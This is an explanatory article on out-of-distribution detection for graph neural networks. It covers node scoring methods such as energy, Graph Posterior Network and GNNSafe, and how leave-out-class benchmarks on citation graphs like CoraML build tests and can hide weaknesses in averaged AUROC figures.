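# Out-of-distribution detection on graphs: what leave-out-class benchmarks measure and where they mislead

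## Graph classifiers and unfamiliar nodes

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from the data a model learned from. On a graph, a set of items (nodes) joined by links (edges), the input may be a single node or an entire graph. The task matters because a classifier returns an answer even for unfamiliar inputs, and that answer can be confident but wrong. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an online shop whose model judges transactions by their links to accounts, devices and payment tokens. When fraud patterns change, the model receives transactions unlike those in its training data, and a detector could hold these back for further checks.

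In a test of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the nodes defined as familiar are called in-distribution (ID) nodes, and the rest are called OOD nodes. Researchers usually build these tests by withholding some classes from training or by replacing a node's features with noise.

### Classifying the papers in a citation graph

A common test case is Cora, a citation graph of machine-learning papers. Each node is a paper, and an edge joins two papers when one cites the other. A paper's features record which words from a fixed list it contains. Its class is one of seven research fields, which *Graph Signal Processing* (2020) lists as case-based methods, genetic algorithms, neural networks, probabilistic methods, reinforcement learning, rule learning and theory.

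Node classification in a citation graph means predicting the field of every paper when only a few papers have labels. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, used a version of Cora with 2,708 papers, 5,429 links and 1,433 word features. They trained on 20 labeled papers per field (140 in all, about 5% of the graph) and set aside 500 others for tuning and 1,000 for testing.

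With so few labels, the citations have to do part of the work. Kipf and Welling's classifier is a graph neural network (GNN), a model that represents each node by combining its features with those of its neighbours. Researchers call this combining step message passing. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, give a simple version of one round:

h′(v) = σ( W · mean of h(v) and h(u) for every neighbour u of v )

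Here h(v) is the current list of numbers for paper v, which starts as its word features. The model averages that list with the lists of the neighbouring papers, multiplies the result by a table of weights W, and applies a simple nonlinear function σ, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts W until the outputs for the labeled papers match their labels.

Suppose the vocabulary has two words, "reward" and "gene". Paper A contains only "reward", so its features are (1, 0). It is linked to paper B, also (1, 0), and to paper C, which contains both words and has features (1, 1). One round of averaging over the three papers gives A the representation (1, 1/3), which includes a trace of "gene", although that word does not occur in A. A second round brings in papers two citations away. Kipf and Welling use two rounds and, instead of taking a plain average, weight each neighbour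 by how many links it and the receiving paper each have, but features mix in the same way. This complicates detection because a strange paper and its ordinary neighbours end up with some of each other's features in their representations.

How early this mixing starts depends on what the model can access in training. Kipf and Welling used transductive training, in which the test papers stay in the training graph with their words and citations but without their labels. In inductive training, the test nodes are absent and the model has to process them afterwards. Hamilton and colleagues designed GraphSAGE for the inductive case because production systems constantly receive new posts, users and videos. GraphSAGE learns how to aggregate a neighbourhood instead of storing a separate representation for each node, so it can handle a paper that appears after training.

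Song and Wang (2022), in *Learning on Graphs with Out-of-Distribution Nodes*, point out that outliers in image and text research normally appear only in the test set, whereas a transductive graph already contains them during training. In a citation graph, an OOD paper has no label to learn from, but if it lies within two citations of a labeled paper, its words contribute to that paper's representation and so affect the model's weights.

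Averaging over neighbours makes most sense when neighbours resemble each other. Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to share a class, and heterophily is the opposite tendency. *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) illustrates homophily with citation graphs, where papers tend to cite work in their own area, and heterophily with supply chains, where suppliers link to manufacturers and not to other suppliers. The simplest measure is edge homophily, the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class. It is 0.81 for Cora and below 0.05 for roman-empire, a graph whose nodes are words and whose classes are grammatical roles.

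Raw edge homophily can be high even when links have nothing to do with the classes. If 98% of the nodes belong to one class and links form at random, it is about 0.96. Adjusted homophily subtracts the share of same-class links expected by chance and rescales the result, so that random linking gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. Cora's adjusted value is 0.77, which implies that about 17% of its links would join papers from the same field by chance alone. Cora is strongly homophilic by either measure. A single figure for a whole graph still does not show local variation. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues, 2026) stresses that one graph routinely contains both homophilic and heterophilic neighbourhoods.

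This section concerns scoring individual nodes in a graph. Whole-graph detection instead treats each graph, often a molecule, as one example. The model then needs an extra step, which *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) calls the readout, to turn the node representations into one list of numbers for the entire graph. A molecule can be OOD because familiar atoms are arranged in an unfamiliar way, even when no single atom is OOD. In a citation graph, by contrast, ID and OOD papers cite each other, and the detector has to judge each paper individually.

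### Why every paper gets one of the listed fields

Song and Wang describe how unlisted papers get into such a graph. Someone sorting AI papers by topic might collect them with a web crawler that starts from known papers and follows references for several steps. Because AI papers cite work in neuroscience and mathematics, the crawler collects papers from those fields too. Song and Wang expect irrelevant nodes to outnumber relevant ones in some real networks.

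A classifier trained on Cora's seven fields cannot label a paper "neuroscience". Its last step takes seven numbers, one per field, and converts them into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each number and divides each result by their total. The seven probabilities therefore always add up to 1. If a neuroscience paper full of words like "neuron" and "network" produces a 4 for neural networks and a 0 for each of the other six fields, neural networks gets 54.6 / 60.6, or 90%, because *e*⁴ is about 54.6 and *e*⁰ is 1. If all seven numbers were equal, each field would get 14%, and a program that reports the most probable field would still name one of the seven.

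*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) traces part of the problem to this closed list of classes and proposes a replacement, OpenMax, which can assign some probability to an "unknown" option instead of dividing it all among the known classes. The harder task of measuring how far an input lies from the training data remains.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that there is no reason to expect a classifier to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs. A classifier learns whatever separates its classes from each other, so a network that distinguishes cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of them if the picture contains a feature that separates the two. Li and colleagues conclude that no adjustment of the scoring rule can fully fix this. Their experiments use images, though, and a node has links as well as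 features. A paper's citations may show that it is from outside machine learning even when its words don't.

### Three reasons to flag a paper

"Unfamiliar" can mean several things, and a user may care about only one of them.

The paper may belong to a new class, like the neuroscience paper. Song and Wang define OOD nodes as nodes whose labels do not occur in the training set.

In a citation graph, a paper's features may also be corrupted while its field stays the same. This happens even when no experimenter alters the data. Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Posterior Network*, examined the papers in the CoraML citation graph to which their model assigned the highest uncertainty based on text alone. Many had short or odd abstracts, and one consisted only of "Internal Report 97-01".

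The classifier's prediction may also be wrong, even for an ordinary paper. Detecting such errors is called failure detection. *TrustLoRA* (2025), which concerns images, defines the task as accepting an input only if it comes from a known class and the classifier has labeled it correctly.

The three aims give different verdicts on the same papers:

| Paper and prediction | New class? | Corrupted features? | Wrong prediction? |
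|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning paper, correct field | no | no | no |
| Rule-learning paper, predicted as theory | no | no | yes |
| Reinforcement-learning paper with scrambled words, correct field | no | yes | no |
| Reinforcement-learning paper with scrambled words, wrong field | no | yes | yes |
| Neuroscience paper, any predicted field | yes | no | yes |

Researchers disagree most about the third row. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) reports that some image benchmarks count every altered picture as OOD, while others count them all as ID on the ground that a good model should cope with the alteration. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) disputes the second position, arguing that some alterations leave the classifier with no sensible task to perform, even though the list of classes has not changed. On a graph, the classifier may also be able to infer the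 right field from a node's neighbours when its words do not reveal it. Stadler and colleagues therefore check both whether the uncertainty score picks out the altered nodes and whether the classifier still gets those nodes right.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) makes a broader criticism, again about images. Most OOD papers say detection is needed to catch a classifier's mistakes, yet they test against an "outlier" label that ignores whether the classifier was right. Such a test rewards a detector for accepting the misclassified rule-learning paper in the second row. The criticism is fair wherever the stated purpose is to prevent errors. It applies less to a librarian who wants to find out which new fields have appeared in the collection, because failure detection would flag the neuroscience papers along with every ordinary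 mistake.

A related distinction is between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data, and collecting more data would not remove it. For example, a paper that trains a neural network by reinforcement learning fits two of Cora's fields, and labeling a thousand more papers would not settle which one is right. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data should reduce it. With some labeled neuroscience papers and an eighth class, the model could learn to classify the crawler's stray papers. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) illustrates epistemic uncertainty with a model that learns a sine curve from points between −π and π. Outside that range, the model's predictions go wrong and its estimated uncertainty grows.

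The two kinds of uncertainty roughly match the reasons for flagging a node. Stadler and colleagues found epistemic uncertainty better for detecting OOD nodes and aleatoric uncertainty better for detecting misclassified ones. The match depends on good estimates of both, and the airplane example shows how a classifier's confidence can be a poor estimate of its epistemic uncertainty.

### Measuring detection with AUROC

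A detector gives each node a detection score, with higher scores for more unfamiliar nodes, and flags the nodes whose scores exceed a threshold. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Cai and colleagues define it as the probability that a randomly chosen OOD node has a higher score than a randomly chosen ID node, with a tie counting as half.

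Suppose two OOD papers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three ID papers score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of one OOD and one ID paper. The score of 0.9 exceeds all three ID scores, and 0.4 exceeds two of them, so the OOD paper scores higher in five pairs and the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. If the ID paper at 0.5 had scored 0.4 instead, it would have tied with the second OOD paper. A tie counts as half a win, so the AUROC would have been 5.5/6, or 92%.

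The name comes from a second way to calculate the same number. As the threshold falls from its highest value, a curve plots the share of OOD papers flagged so far (vertical) against the share of ID papers flagged so far (horizontal). The OOD paper at 0.9 raises the curve to 1/2. The ID paper at 0.5 moves it right by 1/3, the OOD paper at 0.4 raises it to 1, and the last two ID papers move it right by the remaining 2/3. The area under the curve is 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/6.

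The result depends only on the order of the scores, so changing 0.9 to 0.51 would leave it at 83%. A user cannot choose a threshold from this figure alone. A detector that scores at random gets 50% on average, and one that gets well below 50% tends to rank familiar nodes as more unfamiliar than the unfamiliar ones.

Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a standard detector could pick out dogs. The detector scores a picture by how far its internal representation lies from those of the training classes. Its AUROC was 0.537, close to chance, meaning that a random dog outscored a random picture from the training classes in about 54 of every 100 pairs. Training had never required the classifier to distinguish dogs from cats, and its representations of the two overlapped.

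## How a detector scores a node

The last layer of a node classifier outputs one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits to probabilities. The simplest detectors compute a score from the logits or probabilities of a trained classifier without modifying it. In the formulas below, z_c is a node's logit for class c, p_c is its softmax probability for that class, and logarithms are natural.

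### Three scores from the same logits

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability of the predicted class. Subtracting it from 1 gives a score that rises with unfamiliarity:

MSP score = 1 − max p_c

Entropy takes all the probabilities into account. It is 0 when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log C for C classes, when every class has the same share:

entropy = −Σ p_c log p_c

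Energy skips the softmax step and works on the logits:

E = −log Σ exp(z_c)

The table uses a classifier with three classes and two invented papers, P and Q. Its bottom row shows Q again with 4 added to each logit.

| Paper | Logits | Probabilities | MSP score | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4, 4, 0 | 0.495, 0.495, 0.009 | 0.50 | 0.74 | −4.70 |
| Q | 1, 0, 0 | 0.576, 0.212, 0.212 | 0.42 | 0.98 | −1.55 |
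| Q, shifted by 4 | 5, 4, 4 | 0.576, 0.212, 0.212 | 0.42 | 0.98 | −5.55 |

P has strong support for two classes and almost none for the third, while Q has weak support for all three. MSP rates P as more unfamiliar because P's most likely class has a lower probability than Q's. Entropy rates Q as more unfamiliar because Q's probability is spread over all three classes. Energy also ranks Q as more unfamiliar, because Q's logits are small. The shift then reverses the energy ranking but leaves every probability unchanged, because the added constant cancels when softmax divides by the total.

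Under the definition above, higher energy means a node is more unfamiliar, and *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) flags a node when its energy exceeds a threshold. Other papers report negative energy, so that higher means more familiar. The two conventions contain the same information, but mixing them up turns an AUROC of 90% into 10%. Cai and colleagues also give a version with a temperature T, E = −T log Σ exp(z_c / T). Setting T to 1 recovers the formula above, and as T shrinks towards 0, the energy approaches the negative of the largest logit.

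The usual training loss for a node of class y is −z_y + log Σ exp(z_c), and reducing it raises the logit of the correct class. Wu and colleagues argue from this loss that training lowers the energy of ID nodes overall. But a small gradient step on the logits themselves changes the energy in proportion to Σ p_c² − p_y, where p_c is the predicted probability of class c, so the energy falls only if p_y is greater than Σ p_c². This condition holds once the correct class is clearly ahead and fails for a node that the classifier gets badly wrong. The argument also covers only ID nodes, so it doesn't show that the energy of OOD nodes stays high.

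### Counting evidence

In the table, exp(z_c) can also be read as the amount of evidence for class c. P then has evidence of 54.6, 54.6 and 1, a total of about 110, and Q has 2.7, 1 and 1, a total of 4.7. MSP and entropy depend only on the proportions, while energy is the negative logarithm of the total. *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* (Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and Günnemann, 2024) uses this correspondence to connect energy scores with a family of models that predict evidence directly.

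Such a model gives each node a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. Its parameters are

α_c = 1 + β_c

where the 1 is a starting value for every class and β_c is a pseudo-count. A β_c of 20 means that the model treats the node as if it had 20 labeled examples of class c to go on. The total of the parameters is α₀, and the expected probability of class c is α_c / α₀.

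Aleatoric uncertainty depends on the proportions of the class counts, and epistemic uncertainty depends on their total. With three classes, pseudo-counts of (0, 0, 0) and (49, 49, 49) both give each class an expected probability of 1/3, so both nodes have the highest possible aleatoric uncertainty. Including a prior count of 1 per class, their totals are 3 and 150, so only the node without evidence is epistemically uncertain. Pseudo-counts of (147, 0, 0) also give a total of 150, but the leading class has an expected probability of 99%, so both kinds of uncertainty are low.

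Stadler and colleagues use −max(α_c / α₀) as the aleatoric score and −α₀ as the epistemic score in their detection tests. Some papers instead report vacuity, defined as C / α₀, which is 1 for the node without evidence and 0.02 for the other two. Vacuity falls whenever α₀ rises, so it ranks nodes in the same order as −α₀ and gives the same AUROC.

Evidence can come from a node's distance to labeled nodes instead of its features. Stadler and colleagues include a baseline called the graph kernel Dirichlet estimate (GKDE), in which each labeled node adds to the count for its own class, and adds less the farther it is from the node being scored. A labeled paper adds about 0.24 at one link away, 0.05 at two links and 0.004 at three. A paper far from all labeled papers therefore keeps a total close to C, whatever words it contains.

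### Graph Posterior Network

Stadler and colleagues' Graph Posterior Network (GPN) takes its evidence from features and then spreads it over the graph. It works in five steps.

1. A small neural network, the encoder, turns each paper's word features into a short list of numbers. It does not use the citations.
2. For every class, GPN fits a probability density over these lists. The density is high where training papers of that class cluster and approaches zero far away from them. GPN builds it with a normalising flow, a chain of invertible transformations that bends a simple distribution into a more flexible one.
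3. GPN multiplies each density by a fixed number, the certainty budget, to get the feature pseudo-counts β_c^ft. In most of the experiments the budget grows exponentially with the length of the encoder's list.
4. The pseudo-counts spread over the graph. The new count for paper v is a weighted average of the counts of all papers u:

   β_c^agg(v) = Σ_u Π(v, u) · β_c^ft(u)

5. Adding 1 to each averaged count gives the Dirichlet parameters.

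The weights Π(v, u) come from personalised PageRank. A random walk starts at v and, at each step, either jumps back to v with a fixed probability or follows a random link. Π(v, u) is the long-run share of steps that land on u. The weights for each v add up to 1 and are largest for v itself and for papers that are close to it or connected to it by many paths. GPN approximates them with ten rounds of averaging.

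The encoder and the densities train together on the labeled papers. The loss rewards a high expected log-probability for the correct class. It also includes a small term that rewards spread-out Dirichlet distributions, which discourages unnecessary evidence.

Suppose paper v has scrambled words, so its feature pseudo-counts are (0, 0, 0). Its two neighbours have (40, 4, 0) and (36, 0, 4), and the PageRank weights are 0.5 for v and 0.25 for each neighbour. The averaged counts are (19, 1, 1), which give Dirichlet parameters of (20, 2, 2). GPN therefore predicts the first class with an expected probability of 83%.

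The example gives paper v two epistemic scores. The score without network effects uses the total after step 3, which is 0, the lowest possible, so v looks completely unfamiliar. The score with network effects uses the total after step 4, which is 21, so v looks fairly ordinary. Both scores are legitimate, because the first is based on the paper's own words and the second also takes the surrounding papers into account. An ordinary graph convolutional network cannot produce both, since it never computes a result from v's words alone.

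Stadler and colleagues prove that the total with network effects is the PageRank-weighted average of the feature totals, which here is 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 44 + 0.25 × 40 = 21. More evidence at any neighbour therefore makes v look more familiar. This rule assumes homophily, and Stadler and colleagues state that they did not design GPN for heterophilic graphs. The two scores also pick out different papers. In CoraML, the odd abstracts stood out in the score without network effects, while 78 of the 100 papers rated most uncertain with network effects lay outside the graph's largest connected part.

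The encoder limits both scores. Like any network trained only to separate its classes, it may discard features that do not help with that task, and a density over its output cannot detect changes in them. Stadler and colleagues acknowledge that GPN is likely to miss such changes.

### Averaging energy over neighbours

GNNSafe, the detector of Wu and colleagues, is simpler. It computes the energy of every node from a trained GNN and then averages energies over links:

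E_new(v) = α · E(v) + (1 − α) · mean of E(u) for every neighbour u of v

α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its own energy a node keeps, and is unrelated to the Dirichlet parameters. By default, α is 0.5 and the averaging runs twice. If paper Q has an energy of −1.55 and three neighbours with energies of −4.7, −5.0 and −3.8 (mean −4.5), one round changes Q's energy to 0.5 × (−1.55) + 0.5 × (−4.5), or about −3.0. This step has no weights to train, so anyone can add it to an existing classifier.

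More rounds let more distant nodes affect a node's score, but they also make the scores more similar. Wu and colleagues tried between 1 and 64 rounds in GNNSafe++, a variant of the detector that also trains on example OOD nodes. AUROC first rose and then fell, and they attribute the fall to scores becoming too similar to tell nodes apart. The variant's training adds a squared penalty whenever an ID node's energy rises above one limit or an example OOD node's energy falls below another.

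GPN averages evidence over neighbours, while GNNSafe averages energies, which correspond to negative logarithms of evidence. For three equally weighted nodes with total evidence of 100, 100 and 1, averaging the evidence gives 67. Averaging the energies gives −3.07, which corresponds to evidence of about 21.5. A single neighbour with very little evidence therefore affects GNNSafe more, while one with very large evidence affects GPN more.

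The score also depends on whether a detector averages over neighbours before or after it combines the classes. Fuchsgruber and colleagues build a detector called GEBM around this difference. Suppose two neighbouring papers have logits of (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0). Each has an energy of −4.04, so averaging their energies gives −4.04, the same as if the papers agreed. Averaging their logits first gives (2, 2, 0), whose energy is −2.76, so the disagreement raises the score.

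GEBM computes both versions, plus each node's energy without averaging. It uses logits that the classifier produces with all links removed, so the energy without averaging depends only on features. It combines the three energies as log(exp(E₁) + exp(E₂) + exp(E₃)), a smooth maximum, so a high value in any one of them gives the node a high score. GEBM also adds a term for the distance from the training classes, because logit-based energy can become arbitrarily low far from the training data.

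### Keeping extreme energies in check

Averaging can spread one node's extreme energy to its neighbours' scores. If the neighbour of Q with an energy of −3.8 had −40 instead, the neighbours' mean would drop from −4.5 to about −16.6, and Q would end up at −9.1. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs*, trace such values to two properties of energy. Energy has no upper or lower limit, and adding a constant to all of a node's logits, as in the shifted version of Q in the table, changes its energy without changing the classification loss, so training doesn't favour either version.

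Their method, NODESAFE, keeps GNNSafe's averaging step and adds two penalties to the training of the classifier:

- The norm penalty is the variance of the logits' length across nodes, divided by the mean length. Length here is the square root of the sum of squared logits. It is 5.7 for P, 1 for Q and 7.5 for the shifted Q.
- The sum penalty is the variance of the summed logits, divided by their mean. Shifting Q by 4 raises its sum from 1 to 13, so a classifier that keeps the sums similar can no longer shift nodes freely.

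Yang and colleagues state that if all logit vectors had the same length M, the negative energy would lie between log C − M/√C and log C + M/√C. The lower limit is correct, but the upper one is too low for large M. For example, the logits (10, 0, 0) have length 10, so the stated upper limit is 6.9, but the negative energy is 10.0. The energy is still bounded, because log C + M is always a valid upper limit. The sum penalty as printed is also flawed, because if the mean sum were negative, the penalty would fall as variance rose.

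The penalties also act on the nodes available in training, and they encourage similar lengths but don't guarantee them, so a test node can still have an extreme energy. On Cora, Yang and colleagues report that NODESAFE raised AUROC from GNNSafe's 87.5% to 94.1% when the OOD nodes came from a graph with artificially generated links. When the OOD nodes came from withheld classes, AUROC rose only from 92.8% to 93.8%.

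### Changing the links before averaging

*Revisiting Score Propagation in Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces GRASP, which leaves the classifier and its scores alone and changes the graph on which the scores spread. Averaging scores across links does little good if many of the links join ID nodes to OOD nodes, so GRASP adds links between ID nodes. It adds them among the labeled training nodes, which are certain to be ID, because it is unknown which test nodes are ID.

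It first sorts the test nodes by MSP and takes the most confident ones as likely ID and the least confident ones as likely OOD, about 5% at each end by default. For every training node i, it then counts links to both groups:

h(i) = links to likely ID nodes / (links to likely OOD nodes + 1)

A training paper with six links to likely ID papers and one to a likely OOD paper gets h = 6 / (1 + 1) = 3. A paper with two links to likely ID papers and three to likely OOD papers gets h = 2 / (3 + 1) = 0.5. GRASP selects the half of the training nodes with the highest h, links them all to each other, and averages the scores over the graph with these added links for eight rounds. It averages MSP scores by default, but energy and other scores also work.

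The new links turn each selected node's score into an average over many nodes that are known to be familiar. Later rounds pass this average to the selected nodes' test neighbours. If the selection has worked, most of these neighbours are ID, so ID nodes move towards the familiar end of the scale more than OOD nodes do. There would be many new links, but a program can compute their effect from one sum over the selected nodes, without storing the links.

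Ma and colleagues tested the selection rule on five small graphs, including Cora. Average AUROC was 85.2% when the top half of the training nodes got new links, 81.2% with a random half and 77.8% with the bottom half. When they instead added links among the likely ID test nodes and among the likely OOD ones, average AUROC fell to 65.9%. In that setup, a wrong guess about a test node directly affects the averaging, whereas in GRASP it only affects which of the known ID nodes get new links.

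### Sets of probabilities and sets of classes

Two recent designs replace the softmax layer with an output that can leave the class probabilities partly undetermined. In *Credal Graph Neural Networks* (Tolloso and Bacciu, 2025), the network outputs a midpoint and a half-length for each class. These define a range of logits, which a modified softmax turns into a lower and an upper probability. The node's credal set contains every probability distribution within these bounds. Total uncertainty is the highest entropy of any distribution in the set, aleatoric uncertainty is the lowest, and epistemic uncertainty is the difference between them.

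For three classes with midpoints of 0 and half-lengths of 0, every probability is exactly 1/3. The highest and lowest entropy are both 1.10, so epistemic uncertainty is 0. With half-lengths of 1, each probability may lie between 0.06 and 0.79. The highest entropy is still 1.10, but the lowest is 0.65, so epistemic uncertainty is 0.45. In the main version of the model, the layer that produces these ranges receives the node's original features and its representations from every layer of the GNN, so information that message passing has blurred remains available.

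*Random-Set Graph Neural Networks* (Woodley, Tolloso and colleagues, 2026) assigns weight, called mass, to sets of classes. Suppose the model, classifying a paper by topic, puts a mass of 0.5 on "neural networks", 0.3 on "neural networks or theory" and 0.2 on "neural networks, theory or rule learning". To get ordinary probabilities, it divides each mass equally among the classes in its set, which gives neural networks 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.07, or 72%. The lower probability of neural networks is the mass on that class alone, 0.5, and the upper probability is the total mass on all sets that contain it, 1. The difference, 0.5, is the credal width, which serves as the epistemic score.

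The number of possible sets doubles with each additional class, so for larger problems the model uses each class on its own plus a limited selection of larger sets. Its training target for a labeled node puts all the mass on the correct class alone, which corresponds to a width of 0. No training example has a wide set as its target, so the network produces one on an unfamiliar node only if it fails to reproduce the pattern it was trained on.

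## Holding out classes: how the test is built and what it reports

A leave-out-class test produces unfamiliar nodes from an ordinary labeled graph. The experimenter hides some classes from the classifier during training, then checks whether the detector gives nodes from those classes higher scores than nodes from the other classes. The test works on any graph with three or more classes, such as PubMed, a citation graph with three, because withholding one class leaves at least two for the classifier to tell apart.

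### The procedure

1. Divide the classes into retained classes, which count as ID, and withheld classes, which count as OOD.
2. Split the nodes into training, validation and test groups. Remove the withheld classes from the training labels and, to keep tuning free of OOD nodes, from the validation labels too.
3. Either keep the withheld nodes in the graph, with their features and links but no labels, or delete them until the test.
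4. Train a classifier with one output per retained class, using the validation nodes to decide when to stop.
5. Give every test node a predicted class and a detection score.
6. Compute AUROC over all test nodes. Compute ID accuracy over the test nodes of the retained classes only, since the classifier has no output for the others.
7. Repeat with different splits and starting weights, and average the results.

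Stadler and colleagues, for example, withhold three of the seven classes in CoraML, a relative of Cora with 2,995 papers. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) closely follow this selection in one of the tests in *Evidential Uncertainty Probes for Graph Neural Networks*. They list the withheld classes as 4, 5 and 6, using the dataset's own numbering, which starts at 0.

The three withheld classes contain 1,345 papers (44.91%), which leaves 1,650 in classes 0 to 3. Stadler and colleagues use 5% of the papers for training, 15% for validation and 80% for testing, and sample each class in proportion to its size. An exactly proportional split would give the classifier about 82 labeled papers from the four retained classes. The test would contain about 1,320 ID papers and 1,076 OOD papers, which form 1.42 million pairs of one OOD and one ID paper. GPN's AUROC of 86.28% on this graph would mean that the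 OOD paper has the higher score in about 1.23 million of those pairs.

ID accuracy in this test differs from the usual accuracy on CoraML because the classifier chooses among four classes instead of seven. In a side experiment on validation papers, GPN classified 81.57% correctly when trained on all seven classes, and 89.17% of the retained-class papers correctly when trained with three classes withheld.

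### From Zhao to Stadler

Stadler and colleagues adopted their design from *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data*, by Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020). That study used three citation graphs, one graph of physics co-authors and two graphs of Amazon products that customers often buy together. According to the paper, the experimenters withheld one to four classes chosen at random, but its table shows five of ten classes withheld for Amazon Computers. They trained on 20 labeled nodes from each retained class and tested on 1,000 nodes. For Cora, this meant 80 training papers from four classes and a test set in which 38% of the papers were OOD.

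Zhao and colleagues tested which kind of uncertainty best reveals a withheld class. Their detector is a GNN that predicts a Dirichlet distribution for each node. During training, an extra loss term pulls the prediction towards the distance-based GKDE estimate. Vacuity scored best on all six graphs, with AUROC between 74.6% on PubMed and 93.4% on Amazon Photo. The entropy of an ordinary GNN scored 2 to 14 points lower. Most of the gain on Amazon Photo came from the GKDE term, without which vacuity reached only 64.0%.

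Zhao and colleagues and Stadler and colleagues use "epistemic uncertainty" for two different quantities, which is why their results seem to disagree. Zhao and colleagues measure how much a node's predicted probabilities change when the network's weights vary. They rank this among the worst scores for the task, with an AUROC of 32.2% on Amazon Photo. Stadler and colleagues rank epistemic uncertainty above aleatoric uncertainty, but for GPN they use −α₀, which ranks nodes as vacuity does. Both studies measure total evidence, and both find that a low value is a useful sign of a withheld class.

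Stadler and colleagues expanded the test into a larger benchmark, comparing GPN with 13 baselines, including dropout, ensembles, Gaussian processes, energy scores and two methods without trained parameters, on eight graphs. On seven of the graphs, they drew 10 random splits and trained each model from 10 starting points per split, for 100 runs per model. The Gaussian processes were too slow for this, so they used a single starting point for those. On the eighth graph, OGBN-Arxiv, which has 169,343 papers, they used the public split by publication year and averaged 10 runs. They also reported ID accuracy next to AUROC, whereas Zhao and colleagues had given no accuracy for the classifiers in their OOD test.

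### Results on three graphs

The table gives the AUROC values from the main comparison, in percent. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for the aleatoric score and the second is for the epistemic score.

| Method | CoraML | Amazon Photos | OGBN-Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPN, with network effects | 83.25 / 86.28 | 82.72 / 91.98 | 66.33 / 74.82 |
| GPN, without network effects (epistemic only) | 80.95 | 76.57 | 62.17 |
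| GNN trained towards GKDE | 82.23 / 82.09 | 73.65 / 69.09 | 68.84 / 72.44 |
| Ensemble of 10 GNNs | 81.85 / 74.24 | 82.72 / 88.53 | 65.93 / 70.77 |
| GNN with energy score | 81.70 / 83.15 | 82.44 / 79.64 | 64.91 / 64.50 |
| GNN with dropout | 81.27 / 71.65 | 80.90 / 70.11 | 65.35 / 64.24 |
| Matérn Gaussian process | 83.13 / 82.98 | 87.26 / 86.75 | did not finish |

GPN's epistemic score with network effects performs best on all three graphs, beating the best baseline by 3.1 points on CoraML, 3.5 on Amazon Photos and 2.4 on OGBN-Arxiv. Stadler and colleagues describe the lead as between 2 and 22 points, but the 22-point lead is over the weakest baseline on Amazon Photos. GPN's ID accuracy is 88.51% on CoraML, 94.01% on Amazon Photos and 73.84% on OGBN-Arxiv, each slightly below the ensemble's.

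Averaging evidence over the network raised GPN's AUROC by 5.3 points on CoraML, 15.4 on Amazon Photos and 12.7 on OGBN-Arxiv. The paper's text gives the improvement as 12 to 16 points, which fits only the last two graphs. The gain makes sense if nodes of a withheld class mostly link to each other, because a node with little evidence then has neighbours with little evidence. For the same reason, a detector may do well without using node features. Stadler and colleagues report strong results in this test for label propagation, a baseline with no trained parameters that only spreads the known labels along links.

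In a second experiment on CoraML's validation papers, AUROC depended heavily on when the model averaged evidence. A version that never averaged evidence reached an AUROC of 70.14%. Averaging only after training raised this to 78.45%, and averaging during training as well, as GPN does, raised it to 87.34%. When the model averaged the logarithms of the class counts instead of the counts, AUROC fell to 70.88%, even though ID accuracy rose from 89.17% to 91.17%.

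GPN's design choices also changed the AUROC by a few points. Varying the number of layers in the normalising flow gave AUROCs between 84.14% and 87.34% on the validation papers, and shortening the encoder's list from 16 numbers to 6 gave 88.65%. Each figure is an average of only six runs. Still, the spread is about as large as GPN's lead over the best baseline on CoraML, so the lead reflects the performance of well-tuned GPN more than that of evidence-based detectors in general.

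### What 86% on CoraML establishes

GPN's 86.28% shows only that, with this graph and these splits, GPN usually ranks papers from classes 4 to 6 above papers from classes 0 to 3. Averaging over 100 runs makes the figure more reliable, but the runs vary only the split and the starting weights. The choice of classes is the same in every run, so the average doesn't show how much the figure depends on it.

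The figure also combines several smaller comparisons. If s_w is the share of OOD test nodes that belong to withheld class w, and s_r is the share of ID test nodes that belong to retained class r, then

AUROC = Σ_w Σ_r s_w · s_r · A(w, r)

where A(w, r) is the AUROC for those two classes alone. Suppose one withheld class makes up 75% of the OOD nodes and the detector ranks all of its nodes above every ID node. The other withheld class makes up the remaining 25%, and the detector does no better than chance on it. The overall AUROC is 0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 50% = 87.5%, slightly above GPN's result, although the detector cannot recognise one of the two classes. A table of AUROCs for each withheld class would reveal this, but the average conceals it.

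### Different mixes of test nodes

The formula contains shares within the OOD group and within the ID group, but not the ratio between the groups. A test with 500 random OOD nodes and 500 random ID nodes therefore has the same expected AUROC as one that keeps the graph's natural proportions. Drawing equal numbers from each withheld class would change the expected AUROC, because that alters the shares s_w. In the example, it would fall from 87.5% to 75%.

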